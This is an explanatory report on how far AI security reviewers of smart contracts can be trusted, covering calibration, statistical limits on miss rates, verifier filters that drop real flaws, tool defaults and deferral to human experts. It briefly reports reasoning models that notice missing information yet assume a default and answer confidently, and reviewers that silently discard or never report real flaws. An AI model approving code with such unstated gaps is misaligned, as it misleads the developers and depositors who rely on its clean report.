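Part of this overconfidence may come from how Siddiq and colleagues asked the question. For the short programs, they told the models to assume the code passed its functional tests, but counted code that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore judge a program's security correctly and still appear overconfident because the program failed the tests. The models are also small or fairly old, and each rated its own code, whereas a contract reviewer usually reads someone else's. Still, the jump from short programs to repositories suggests that testing a reviewer's scores on small, self-contained examples isn't enough to trust them on a large project.

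### Whether reasoning models abstain

A reviewer can also show doubt by declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question doesn't state the weight. Training models to write out a chain of reasoning before they respond, as many recent models do, reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on ordinary questions but generally made them abstain even less.

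Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones behave similarly. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reused questions from AbstentionBench and switched reasoning on and off in four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points but cut correct refusals by about 9 to 24 points. When the researchers weighted errors by their consequences, reasoning helped one model slightly, made almost no difference to two and harmed the fourth.

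Other tests had similar results. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models from six families generally handled unanswerable questions worse than their ordinary versions did. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels.

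*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes reasoning models that routinely identify missing information in their written reasoning, but then assume a default and answer confidently. A two-sentence instruction allowing them to abstain changed this behaviour markedly.

More reasoning can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at its standard and high settings. So a model may abstain less as it reasons more, even while its stated probabilities improve. This is another reason to ask a reviewer for a probability and use separate software to determine when to escalate.

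Contract reviewers also face unanswerable questions, such as when the code calls another contract whose source is missing. The safe response is to abstain. A reasoning model might instead note the gap, assume the missing contract behaves normally, and approve the code.

### The low end of the scale

For a permanent contract, the more harmful error is a confident but wrong "no flaw", and the usual measures are least informative about these verdicts. Researchers often calculate ECE with ten bins of equal width, which puts every contract with a stated flaw risk below 10% in the same bin, whether that risk is above or below the clearing threshold of 0.0125%.

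Suppose a reviewer examines 10,000 contracts and gives half of them a 0.01% chance of a serious flaw, when the true rate in that half is 1%. If its other scores are perfectly calibrated, it has an excellent-looking ECE of only about half a percentage point. But software applying the 0.0125% threshold would clear all 5,000 of those contracts, and about 50 would be flawed, 100 times as many as the scores implied. The accuracy-rejection curve would hardly reveal the problem either, because 50 errors among 10,000 verdicts barely change the average accuracy.

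Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend examining the accepted predictions directly and, for security work, tracking how often the model wrongly calls vulnerable code safe. For a contract reviewer, that means tracking the share of cleared contracts that turn out to be flawed.

Even a perfect result on that measure would apply only to contracts like the ones tested. Scores on individual findings also leave out any flaw that the reviewer never considered. In Dedaub's repeat of eight audits, for example, neither rescaling the agents' scores nor lowering the threshold for mentioning a finding would have recovered a flaw that no agent had considered.

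Repeating the review doesn't solve this if every run has the same blind spot. If five runs all miss a flaw and judge the code sound, a score based on agreement would be 100%.

A score for the whole contract therefore has to allow for flaws the reviewer missed. If 10% of contracts have a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds half of these and raises no false alarms, a contract with no findings still has a 5.3% chance of a serious flaw. That is more than 400 times the clearing threshold, even if the reviewer has scored every finding accurately.

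## Certifying a maximum miss rate from limited data

To set a threshold by comparing the harm from each kind of error, a team needs an estimate of how much harm a missed flaw would do and a probability it can trust, and it may have neither. It can instead choose the highest miss rate it will accept, such as 1%, and look for the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification.

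### Limiting misses first

A reviewer tuned to make as few errors as possible misses a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, because a given miss rate then adds fewer errors to the total. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the scores of important and ordinary cases follow two overlapping bell curves, and the user wants to miss at most 5% of the important ones. If important cases are half as common as ordinary ones, the classifier with the fewest errors misses 25.7% of them. With the same curves, it would miss about 54% if one case in ten were important. A Neyman–Pearson threshold misses 5% in both situations, but it raises a false alarm on about 36% of ordinary cases. Lowering the limit on misses to 1% raises the false-alarm rate to about 63%.

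A team can't observe the true miss rate, so it has to choose the threshold from a sample of known flaws. The obvious method is to pick one that misses no more than 5% of the sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this 1,000 times, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true miss rate of 5% or less. Their own algorithm adds a safety margin. For a contract reviewer, it would work as follows:

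1. Set aside n flawed contracts that nobody used to train the reviewer.
2. Have the reviewer score how safe each one looks, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate v(k), the highest possible chance that a threshold at the kth score has a true miss rate above the limit α:

   v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

4. Choose the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. Clear only contracts that score above the kth.

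The algorithm assumes that the sample and future flawed contracts are independent draws from the same population. The strictest threshold it can choose is the highest score in the sample. With that threshold, the reviewer clears only code that looks safer than every known flawed contract, and v(n) = (1 − α)^n, so the team needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) flawed contracts.

### How many known flaws a limit needs

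The same formula applies to a test of whether a reviewer catches a set of known flaws. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all of 299 independent flaws slightly less than 5% of the time. Catching all 299 therefore supports a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the no-failure figures for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The last column applies the binomial formula to a test with one miss.

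| Highest miss rate, with 95% confidence | Flaws needed if the reviewer misses none | Flaws needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A reviewer that caught all 120 flaws in EVMbench could still have a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 97 of them, a measured miss rate of 19%, but its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

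A reviewer can easily get a perfect score by luck. One that misses 1% of flaws has a 30% chance of catching all 120 flaws in a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same calculation for AI safety tests. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses in a 313-prompt test.

These figures assume independent trials, so running a reviewer 299 times on one flaw shows very little about how it handles other flaws. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Flaws from the same project aren't fully independent either. EVMbench's 120 flaws come from 40 projects, and a perfect result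 on 40 independent projects would show only that the reviewer misses something in at most 7.2% of such projects.

Even a 1% miss rate would be too high to clear the $8 million contract. If 10% of contracts have a serious flaw and the reviewer raises no false alarms, about 0.11% of the contracts it clears are flawed, nine times the 0.0125% threshold. To directly support a flaw rate of 0.0125% among cleared contracts, a team would need about 24,000 cleared contracts, all of them sound.

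Using AI to label more cases seldom solves a shortage of human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared direct human checks with an AI judge that people first had to test for errors. Even under idealised conditions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images.

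### Procedures that choose a threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to limit selective risk, the error rate among the cases that get a verdict. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target error rate and δ, the acceptable probability that the resulting limit is wrong. The procedure sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the cases above that threshold and calculates the highest plausible true error rate with the binomial formula. If this rate is below the target, the procedure tries a looser threshold; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. After about log₂ m steps, it returns a threshold and an upper limit on the error rate.

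Each step is another chance to pass by luck, so the procedure divides δ by the number of steps. With 1,000 labelled cases, the procedure takes ten steps, and certifying a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes 528 error-free verdicts instead of the 299 needed with a single step. In a test on small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images and set δ at 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 79% of new cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the classifier may have to abstain on most cases.

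*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), is more flexible. The user lists candidate thresholds in advance and supplies labelled cases, a limit on some measure of error, and δ. For each threshold, the procedure calculates how unlikely the observed results would be if the true error rate exceeded the limit. It keeps the thresholds for which the results would be unlikely enough, after correcting for the number of thresholds tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps has a true error rate within the limit, so the user can choose the one with the fewest false alarms. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns nothing.

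The simplest allowance divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, certifying a 1% limit on a yes-or-no error takes at least 986 error-free cases. Another method tests the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, usually strictest first, and stops at the first failure. This method doesn't divide δ, so the minimum returns to 299 cases. *Learn then Test* can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on missed flaws and another on false alarms.

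Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. The user supplies n labelled projects, a limit α and a loss for each project, such as the share of its flaws that the reviewer fails to report. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the reviewer becomes more cautious. The procedure chooses the least cautious threshold at which

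n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible result on the next project. For a 1% limit and a maximum loss of 1, the procedure needs only 99 projects with no misses.

The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average, over the choice of sample and the next project. In a test on medical images, the procedure used 1,000 images to hold the average share of missed polyp pixels to 10%. Across 1,000 repeats, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were spread evenly around the average, the miss rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the repeats. A team that calibrates its reviewer once could easily get one of those results without knowing it.

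| Procedure | What it limits | Error-free cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Miss rate, with 95% confidence | 299 |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, 1,000 labelled cases | Error rate among verdicts, with 95% confidence | 528 |
| *Learn then Test*, fixed order | Chosen error rate, with 95% confidence | 299 |
| *Learn then Test*, 1,000 thresholds, δ divided | Chosen error rate, with 95% confidence | 986 |
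| *Conformal Risk Control* | Average loss | 99 |

No threshold can recover a flaw that the reviewer never considered, so none of these procedures could have brought the combined miss rate of Dedaub's agents below about 48%. To guarantee a lower rate, a reviewer would have to escalate code even when it had found nothing suspicious.

### Results with language models

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies *Learn then Test* to programming. Its system, CodeRefuser, has a model write 64 programs and 64 tests for each task, then groups programs that produce the same outputs. In one version, it abstains if no group is large enough. The target was 90% confidence that the average risk of accepting a task and then failing it three times in a row was at most 20%. On one set of short Python problems, CodeRefuser met this limit by refusing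 about 30% of tasks, while meeting it with a score based on token probabilities required refusing more than 80%.

A 20% limit is very loose for a permanent contract. The smaller of the two datasets also left only about 98 tasks for calibration, too few to support a limit below 2.3% at the same confidence level, even with no failures.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, used conformal risk control on language models that sort network alerts by type of attack. The share of alerts that the system handled wrongly without a human stayed at or below the target in 90.3% of configurations. But Li also shows that a system can meet such a target by doing almost nothing, because

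wrong automated decisions = share automated × error rate among automated decisions

A system that automates 2% of alerts and gets half of those wrong still meets a target of errors on at most 1% of all alerts. To prevent this, Li also requires the system to automate a minimum share of alerts. If it must handle at least half of them, the 1% target keeps the error rate among its decisions to 2% or less. A reviewer can similarly meet a limit on the miss rate by flagging every contract.

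Kotte (2026) showed in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that if a model's average error rate is μ, any method that keeps the error rate among its answers to α must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases. A reviewer that gets 10% of verdicts wrong would have to abstain on at least 9.1% of cases to bring the error rate among its remaining verdicts down to 1%, and on more if its confidence score didn't perfectly separate wrong verdicts from right ones. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The most successful of three methods could certify only 80.

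### How the guarantee fails

All these procedures assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. When Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Code reviewers have the same problem. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) found that changes in the data could cut the accuracy of vulnerability detectors by more than 35 percentage points, and that moving to a different software project reduced accuracy the most. CodeRefuser did keep most of its accuracy when Zhou and colleagues calibrated it on one dataset and tested it on another, but both datasets consisted of short Python problems.

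*Conformal Risk Control* includes a correction that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new ones. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of case has become, and it can't correct for kinds of cases absent from the sample. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) warns that even when the average guarantee holds, errors can concentrate in areas with little data. For instance, a low average miss rate over mostly Solidity projects could hide a very high one on Move projects.

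Another remedy is to monitor errors after release. Kotte tested a monitor that received the right answer after each case, and it correctly certified none of the 16 transfers. But the owners of a permanent contract may learn of a missed flaw only when someone exploits it.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose flaws at random. If a reviewer misses 1% of the 1,000 flaws in a set of contracts, an attacker can concentrate on the ten that remain. The attacker may also be able to run the same reviewer to see what it overlooks. *Conformal Risk Control* can handle the worst case within a predefined set of changes, but nobody can list every attack. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification, doesn't depend on random sampling. But its guarantee covers only what someone has specified, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods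 for fact-checking, points out.

Updating the model also invalidates the result. Kotte's proof requires developers to fix the confidence score on separate data before calibration, so a new model or prompt needs a new test. Reusing the old flaws is risky because a team may try many versions until one passes by luck. If ten versions each miss slightly more than 1% of flaws, and their results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will catch all 299. The published procedures correct for testing several thresholds listed in advance, but not for versions tried later.

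The labels also restrict what can be certified, because they include only flaws that somebody found. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, scanned 48,682 add-on packages for AI agents and checked 3,428 flagged cases by hand. The manual checks could remove false alarms but not add flaws that the scanners had missed, so the researchers had to measure those separately. People also disagree about labels. When a second researcher relabelled 150 of the possible code vulnerabilities, agreement was only 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Even a few wrong labels matter when the maximum miss rate is 1%. OpenZeppelin rejected four of the supposed flaws in EVMbench, or 3.3% of the set, so a reviewer that correctly ignored those four would appear to exceed the maximum.

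A partial check is to count the flaws whose cause appears only once in the sample. If there are 15 among 299 flaws, the standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next flaw has a new cause is 15/299, or about 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this kind of risk that remain valid as testing continues. These limits still depend on someone recognising each failure that occurs during testing.

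### Why a limit on misses does not limit losses

A few attacks cause most of the losses, so even a valid upper bound on the share of flaws missed leaves the amount of money at risk uncertain.

A loss-weighted version measures dollars lost instead of flaws missed. *Conformal Risk Control* allows this if the loss has a maximum, which for a single contract is the most an attacker could take. But a high maximum requires far more data. If contracts can lose up to $8 million and the team wants to limit the average loss to $1,000 per contract, it would need 7,999 past contracts with no loss from a missed flaw, or 15,999 if one of them had lost the full $8 million. Measuring the share of each contract's value lost would bring the minimum for a 1% limit back to 99 contracts, but a $1,000 contract would then count as much as an $8 million one.

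Counting false alarms in the loss breaks another condition, that the loss must never rise as the reviewer becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the true loss can then exceed the limit and come close to its maximum possible value. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any more cautious one, which restores the guarantee but can make it much too strict to be useful. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead gives guarantees for procedures where adding or removing one case barely changes the result.

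If the loss has no known maximum, *Learn then Test* offers only an approximation based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. The usual form of the theorem requires a finite variance, but the rough fit to Beyer's data implied an infinite one.

We can limit how often losses exceed a chosen amount without knowing the largest possible loss. For example, 99 past contracts with no loss above $100,000 support an average chance of at most 1% that the next contract will lose more than that. The calculation doesn't limit the size of that loss, which could be $200,000 or $8 million.

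A team could also use *Learn then Test* to set a stricter limit for critical flaws than for minor ones. Each group then needs its own sample, and critical flaws are scarce. Dedaub's eight audits contained only eight critical flaws, and catching all of them would certify a miss rate of at most 31%.

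## Filtering false alarms without discarding real flaws

Most AI reviewers check their candidate flaws before reporting them because many are false, but this check can also discard real flaws. Older scanners, which compare code with known dangerous patterns without running it, also raise many false alarms. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) cites a report in which 91% of 2,166 scanner alerts were noise. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause and found that AI tools and traditional ones often make the same mistake of following only part of a chain of function calls. A second check that reads the rest of the chain can correct this.

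Such checks can remove most false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them with a planted flaw. Between them, four scanners flagged 98.3% of the sound programs. After an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4 checked the alerts, only 6.3% of the sound programs still had one. But the same agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 flawed programs (22%) as false alarms.

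### From search to publication

Suppose the rounding step in the savings contract really is a serious flaw. It can still be lost at any of several stages before it reaches the team. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* documents losses at each stage. Kodus, which sells an AI code reviewer, tested its own product on 136 known bugs from five projects.

An AI reviewer may miss a flaw during its search. Kodus found that its reviewer had often opened the right file and read the exact line without recognising the bug. Whether a reviewer finds a bug also depends partly on chance. The internet company Cloudflare reports that a single run of its early review tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found together.

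Kodus's verifier dropped any finding it couldn't confirm, including seven serious ones in one run. A similar verifier might drop a finding about the rounding step just because it couldn't confirm that an attacker could repeat the withdrawal.

A flaw that passes verification still needs a high enough score to be reported. In one run of Kodus's tool, the search produced ten findings, but the report contained none. The model that rated severity had failed, so the software gave all ten the default rating of medium and then removed everything rated below high.

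Finally, the tool can lose a finding when it tries to publish it. Comments on a pull request must attach to a line in the proposed change, and Kodus's tool silently dropped findings that the verifier had approved if it couldn't match them to a line. Fixing this recovered 11 real bugs in one test. A finding about the rounding step could be lost in the same way if that step were in an older file that the new code calls.

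In all of these cases the team might see an empty report, just as it would if the code were sound.

### Default thresholds in public tools

Anthropic's code-review plugin runs five reviewers in parallel and applies a default confidence threshold of 80 out of 100 to their findings. Users can change this threshold.

Anthropic's security-review command has a similar default. Under the instructions in *security-review.md*, in the company's open-source claude-code-security-review repository, the model should report a flaw only if it is more than 80% confident that someone could exploit it. A separate check then rates each finding from 1 to 10, and the command drops anything below 8. It therefore drops findings that score 7, even though the file describes the top band, 7 to 10, as "likely true vulnerability".

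The file also excludes some kinds of flaw, including denial of service, in which an attacker stops a system from working. The operator of a website can usually restart or patch it after such an attack, but in a permanent contract, a flaw that blocks withdrawals could lock up the deposits for good.

These tools review ordinary code changes, which developers can fix later. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* presents the command as part of everyday development, and developers can ask Claude to fix each problem as soon as it is reported. In that setting, the file's guidance is reasonable: "Better to miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives."

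OpenAI made a similar choice for its Codex reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted "modestly reduced recall" because developers bypass noisy tools. They give a formula for the value of showing a finding:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the finding is correct, S is the cost it saves if correct, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the further damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

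p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose V and F are $100 each. The threshold is 80% if catching an ordinary bug early saves $150, but about 0.6% if catching a flaw saves $36,000, the lowest estimate for the savings contract.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that OpenAI prefers the opposite balance when automated checks grade a model's code during training. There, it tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms. A review before an irreversible release is more like those checks than like everyday code review. The researchers warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

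Some tools let the user choose the balance between false alarms and missed flaws. Anthropic's current code-review command reports only its most confident findings at low and medium effort, and includes less certain ones at higher settings. If the user doesn't specify a level, the command reuses the last one typed, even in an earlier session, and displays a notice. A team that overlooked the notice could give its final code a narrower review than it intended. A C-code reviewer from the security company Trail of Bits prompts the user for the severities to include if they haven't been specified, and its instructions forbid silent defaults for required settings.

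### How much recall verification costs

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how well language models verify scanner alerts, and some of the most relevant figures come from vendors.

Nethermind reports that validation cut the recall of its own product, AuditAgent, from 74% to 67% on EVMbench. The benchmark has 120 known flaws, so the search found about 89 and validation discarded eight or nine of them. The test can't show how many of the other discarded findings were false.

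Kodus had several verifiers try to refute each finding, then used a majority vote to decide whether to keep it. In its published results, the vote removed 135 of 294 false alarms (46%) but also discarded 31 of the 83 real bugs (37%), so precision rose only from 22% to 25%.

Kodus's filter removed about four false alarms for each real bug it lost. In the earlier example, where a missed flaw costs $8 million and a false alarm costs $4,000, a filter would have to remove 2,000 false alarms for each real flaw it dropped to break even. Most of Kodus's bugs would presumably cost far less than $8 million, but the gap between four and 2,000 is very large.

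In their study of add-on packages for AI agents, Li and colleagues found that giving an AI judge more context reduced false alarms but made it discard more real flaws. When given a few lines around the suspicious code, the judge kept 90.5% of the real flaws, and 60% of the findings it kept were real. When given the whole function, it kept only 63.5% of the real flaws, and 66.5% of the findings it kept were real.

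The researchers' filter kept 103 of 104 real flaws. They also checked 50 randomly chosen findings that it had discarded, and none was a real flaw. This means, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of the discarded findings are real. A team can run the same check on its own reviewer, but only if the tool saves the findings it rejects.

An average can hide large differences between types of flaw. Xiong and Zhang's agent dismissed no real flaws in two categories where user input reaches a database-style query, but it dismissed 84.5% of real flaws involving weak hashing, a way of scrambling data that attackers can defeat. It may have treated some real flaws as mere departures from best practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. Many errors in a contract's business logic also depend on what the code is supposed to do, so they may be more like the weak-hashing flaws. Xiong and Zhang advise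 against letting such agents suppress warnings automatically.

### Comparing models on SastBench

Feiglin and Dar built SastBench to test how well AI agents tell real flaws from false alarms. It combines 299 publicly recorded vulnerabilities with 2,438 alerts from the scanner Semgrep. The researchers filtered these alerts and treated them as false alarms without checking each one by hand. The agent receives the suspicious lines and access to the whole project, and must decide whether the flaw is real.

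The table shows six of the twelve configurations. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Model and setup | Precision | Recall | False alarms dismissed per real flaw dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed security prompt | 16.9% | 58.2% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed security prompt | 14.0% | 72.2% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple prompt | 14.2% | 59.1% | 11 |
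| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenHands coding agent | 11.8% | 78.9% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, simple prompt | 14.2% | 46.1% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, simple prompt | 10.0% | 23.5% | 8 |

These results are weak. Keeping every alert would give 10.9% precision and 100% recall, and dismissing alerts at random would remove about eight false alarms for each real flaw.

Feiglin and Dar rank Gemini with the detailed prompt first, using a measure that balances all four outcomes. For a permanent contract, Claude with the same prompt would probably be the better choice because it kept about 42 more real flaws, though it also kept about 480 more false alarms. The paper also reports an F2 score, which is meant to favour recall, but the printed values match the formula for F0.5, which favours precision. A team that chose a reviewer by that column would be selecting for precision instead of recall.

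The detailed prompt raised Claude's recall by 13 percentage points with almost no change in precision. In one example, Claude dismissed a real flaw when given the simple prompt because a variable's name suggested its contents were harmless. When given the detailed prompt, it examined the code meant to block dangerous values and found a gap.

Using a second model as a backup may help less than expected, because the models tended to be right or wrong on the same cases. Feiglin and Dar ran each configuration only once. The models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better. The choice of test also matters, since Xiong and Zhang got much better results on their own data with an older Claude model.

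### What to do with unproved findings

After seeing how many real bugs its verifier rejected, Kodus changed it to discard a finding only when there is a concrete reason to think the finding is false. In the relevant comparison, this roughly doubled the share of known bugs that reached developers, but it also let through more false alarms.

In another experiment, Xiong and Zhang tested their agent on 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, using code newer than the model's training data. The agent kept 27 of 28 real flaws and dismissed 21 of 22 false alarms. When the researchers stopped it from opening other files, it changed its answer to "unknown" on 26 alerts that it had judged correctly, and about 15 of these were real flaws. A reviewer that treated "unknown" as "false alarm" would have discarded more than half of the real flaws in the sample.

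The strictest alternative is to report only what the reviewer can demonstrate. *Veritas* (2026) compared several tools on 20 known flaws in compiled programs. AFL++, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, raised no false alarms but found only two of the flaws. Claude Code found seven but raised many false alarms. A working demonstration is therefore strong evidence that a flaw is real, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't.

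A reviewer can also list uncertain findings separately, which keeps them available without crowding the main report. Anthropic's Code Review similarly writes every finding to a summary table, so the finding remains available even if GitHub rejects the comment. But the table apparently includes only findings that passed verification, so it wouldn't preserve a real flaw that the verifier had wrongly rejected.

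Another option is to set lower thresholds for severe flaws, as the bank in the earlier card-payment example did for large payments. Anthropic's Code Review lets teams write their own rules about what evidence a finding needs for different kinds of flaw or parts of the code. Setting thresholds by severity requires a working severity rating, which Kodus's tool lacked when it lost all ten findings.

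The last option is to report everything and filter later. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, explains why this can improve recall. A model told to "be conservative" or "only report high-severity issues" may search just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it rates as too uncertain or too minor. The guide recommends asking for every issue, including uncertain ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, then filtering in a separate step. If the model has to filter its own findings, the guide recommends stating a concrete threshold rather than using words such as "important".

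CodeRabbit, another company that sells AI code review, saw a pattern consistent with this when it tested Opus 4.8. Critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major ones from 119 to 81, while minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled. CodeRabbit suspects that the model followed conservative instructions more literally than earlier models did, but calls this a working explanation.

Anthropic's own security-review command does not follow the guide's advice. It gives the search step the full set of instructions, including the 80% rule, so the model may drop a real flaw before the flaw reaches the separate check.

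The more findings a reviewer reports, the more time people spend checking them. When Kodus merged the results of several searches, the number of known bugs found rose from 72 to 84, but false alarms rose from 170 to 328, or about 13 extra false alarms for each extra bug. Kodus decided that this was too noisy to be the default and later offered it as an option. If each false alarm took $100 to check, each extra bug would cost about $1,300 to find. That would be well worth paying for a flaw like the one in the savings contract, but not for a minor bug that the team could fix next week.

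A later filter also needs a way to tell real flaws from false alarms. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a group of AI agents that caught 82 of 100 flawed code samples but also flagged 86 of 102 samples in which developers had already fixed the flaw. Weighting the agents' votes differently cut false alarms to 35.3% of the fixed samples, but recall fell to 37.7%. In both cases the system flagged flawed and fixed code at nearly the same rate. Moving the threshold can't separate the two, so the filter has to gather new evidence, for example by reading more of the project or running the code.

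## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

When a filter can't separate real flaws from false alarms, a person has to review the remaining cases. The earlier threshold calculations assumed a fixed fee and a fixed miss rate for the expert, but real experts vary. One may be excellent at spotting accounting errors but poor at cryptography, and may have no time this week. A branch of machine learning called learning to defer takes these differences into account.

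### When a person is worth asking

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is inaccurate on a form of the disease that lacks pigment, so an ordinary abstention rule would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on that form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Chow's rule, which sets a fixed penalty for abstaining, is the special case in which the human reviewer's expected loss is the same for every input.

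Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

L = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1}]

Here h(x) is the model's verdict on case x, m is the expert's verdict and y is the truth. The rule r(x) equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model decides. The two losses, ℓ and ℓ_exp, are the costs of leaving the decision to the model or to the expert, and ℓ_exp can include a charge c(x) for the expert's time. The total is lowest if a case goes to the expert whenever

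expected cost of the expert's errors + c(x) < expected cost of the model's errors

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

The earlier thresholds for the $8 million contract follow the same rule. If the contract has a 0.1% chance of a flaw, it should go to a $1,000 expert who misses 10% of such flaws, but not to one who misses half of them, because flagging the contract would cost less than relying on the second expert.

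Researchers disagree about whether to train the model and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag show that training them separately can fail when the model is too simple to fit every case, because the model won't specialise in the cases that the expert handles badly. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object that a specialised model is weakest on the cases that normally go to people, so it would do badly when the experts were unavailable. This matters less to a team that can postpone its release than to a bank that has to process applications every day.

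### When experts are scarce

If one expert is better than the model and every colleague on all cases, a rule that sends each case to the best decision-maker will send that person everything. Alves and colleagues limit how many cases each person can take from a batch, such as a day's work. Their system estimates how likely the model and each expert are to be right about each case, giving more weight to serious errors. It then searches for the best way to divide the batch within everyone's limits.

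They tested it on suspicious applications for bank accounts, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, and reported an average reduction of 8.4% in the cost of errors. The results were weakest when a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm. In one of the two settings with that ratio, the system did no better than assigning cases at random. In both, it was worse than chance at ranking how likely the experts were to be right. The ratio for the $8 million contract is 2,000, so a team shouldn't assume that the method would work there.

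Most such systems learn their rule in advance from past decisions, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, instead study a system that learns while cases wait in a queue for an expert. Sending one more case to the queue costs the expert's fee plus the expected delay to later cases. The system defers when

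chance that the model is right < 1 − (cost of adding a case to the queue / cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer costs $10,000 and adding a case to the review queue costs $1,000, the system sends a case to a human when the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the cost of adding a case to $3,000, the threshold falls to 70%, and fewer cases go to reviewers. When the queue is full, the system uses the model's answer without review. That may be acceptable for customer questions, but for a permanent contract, holding the release until an expert is free would usually be safer.

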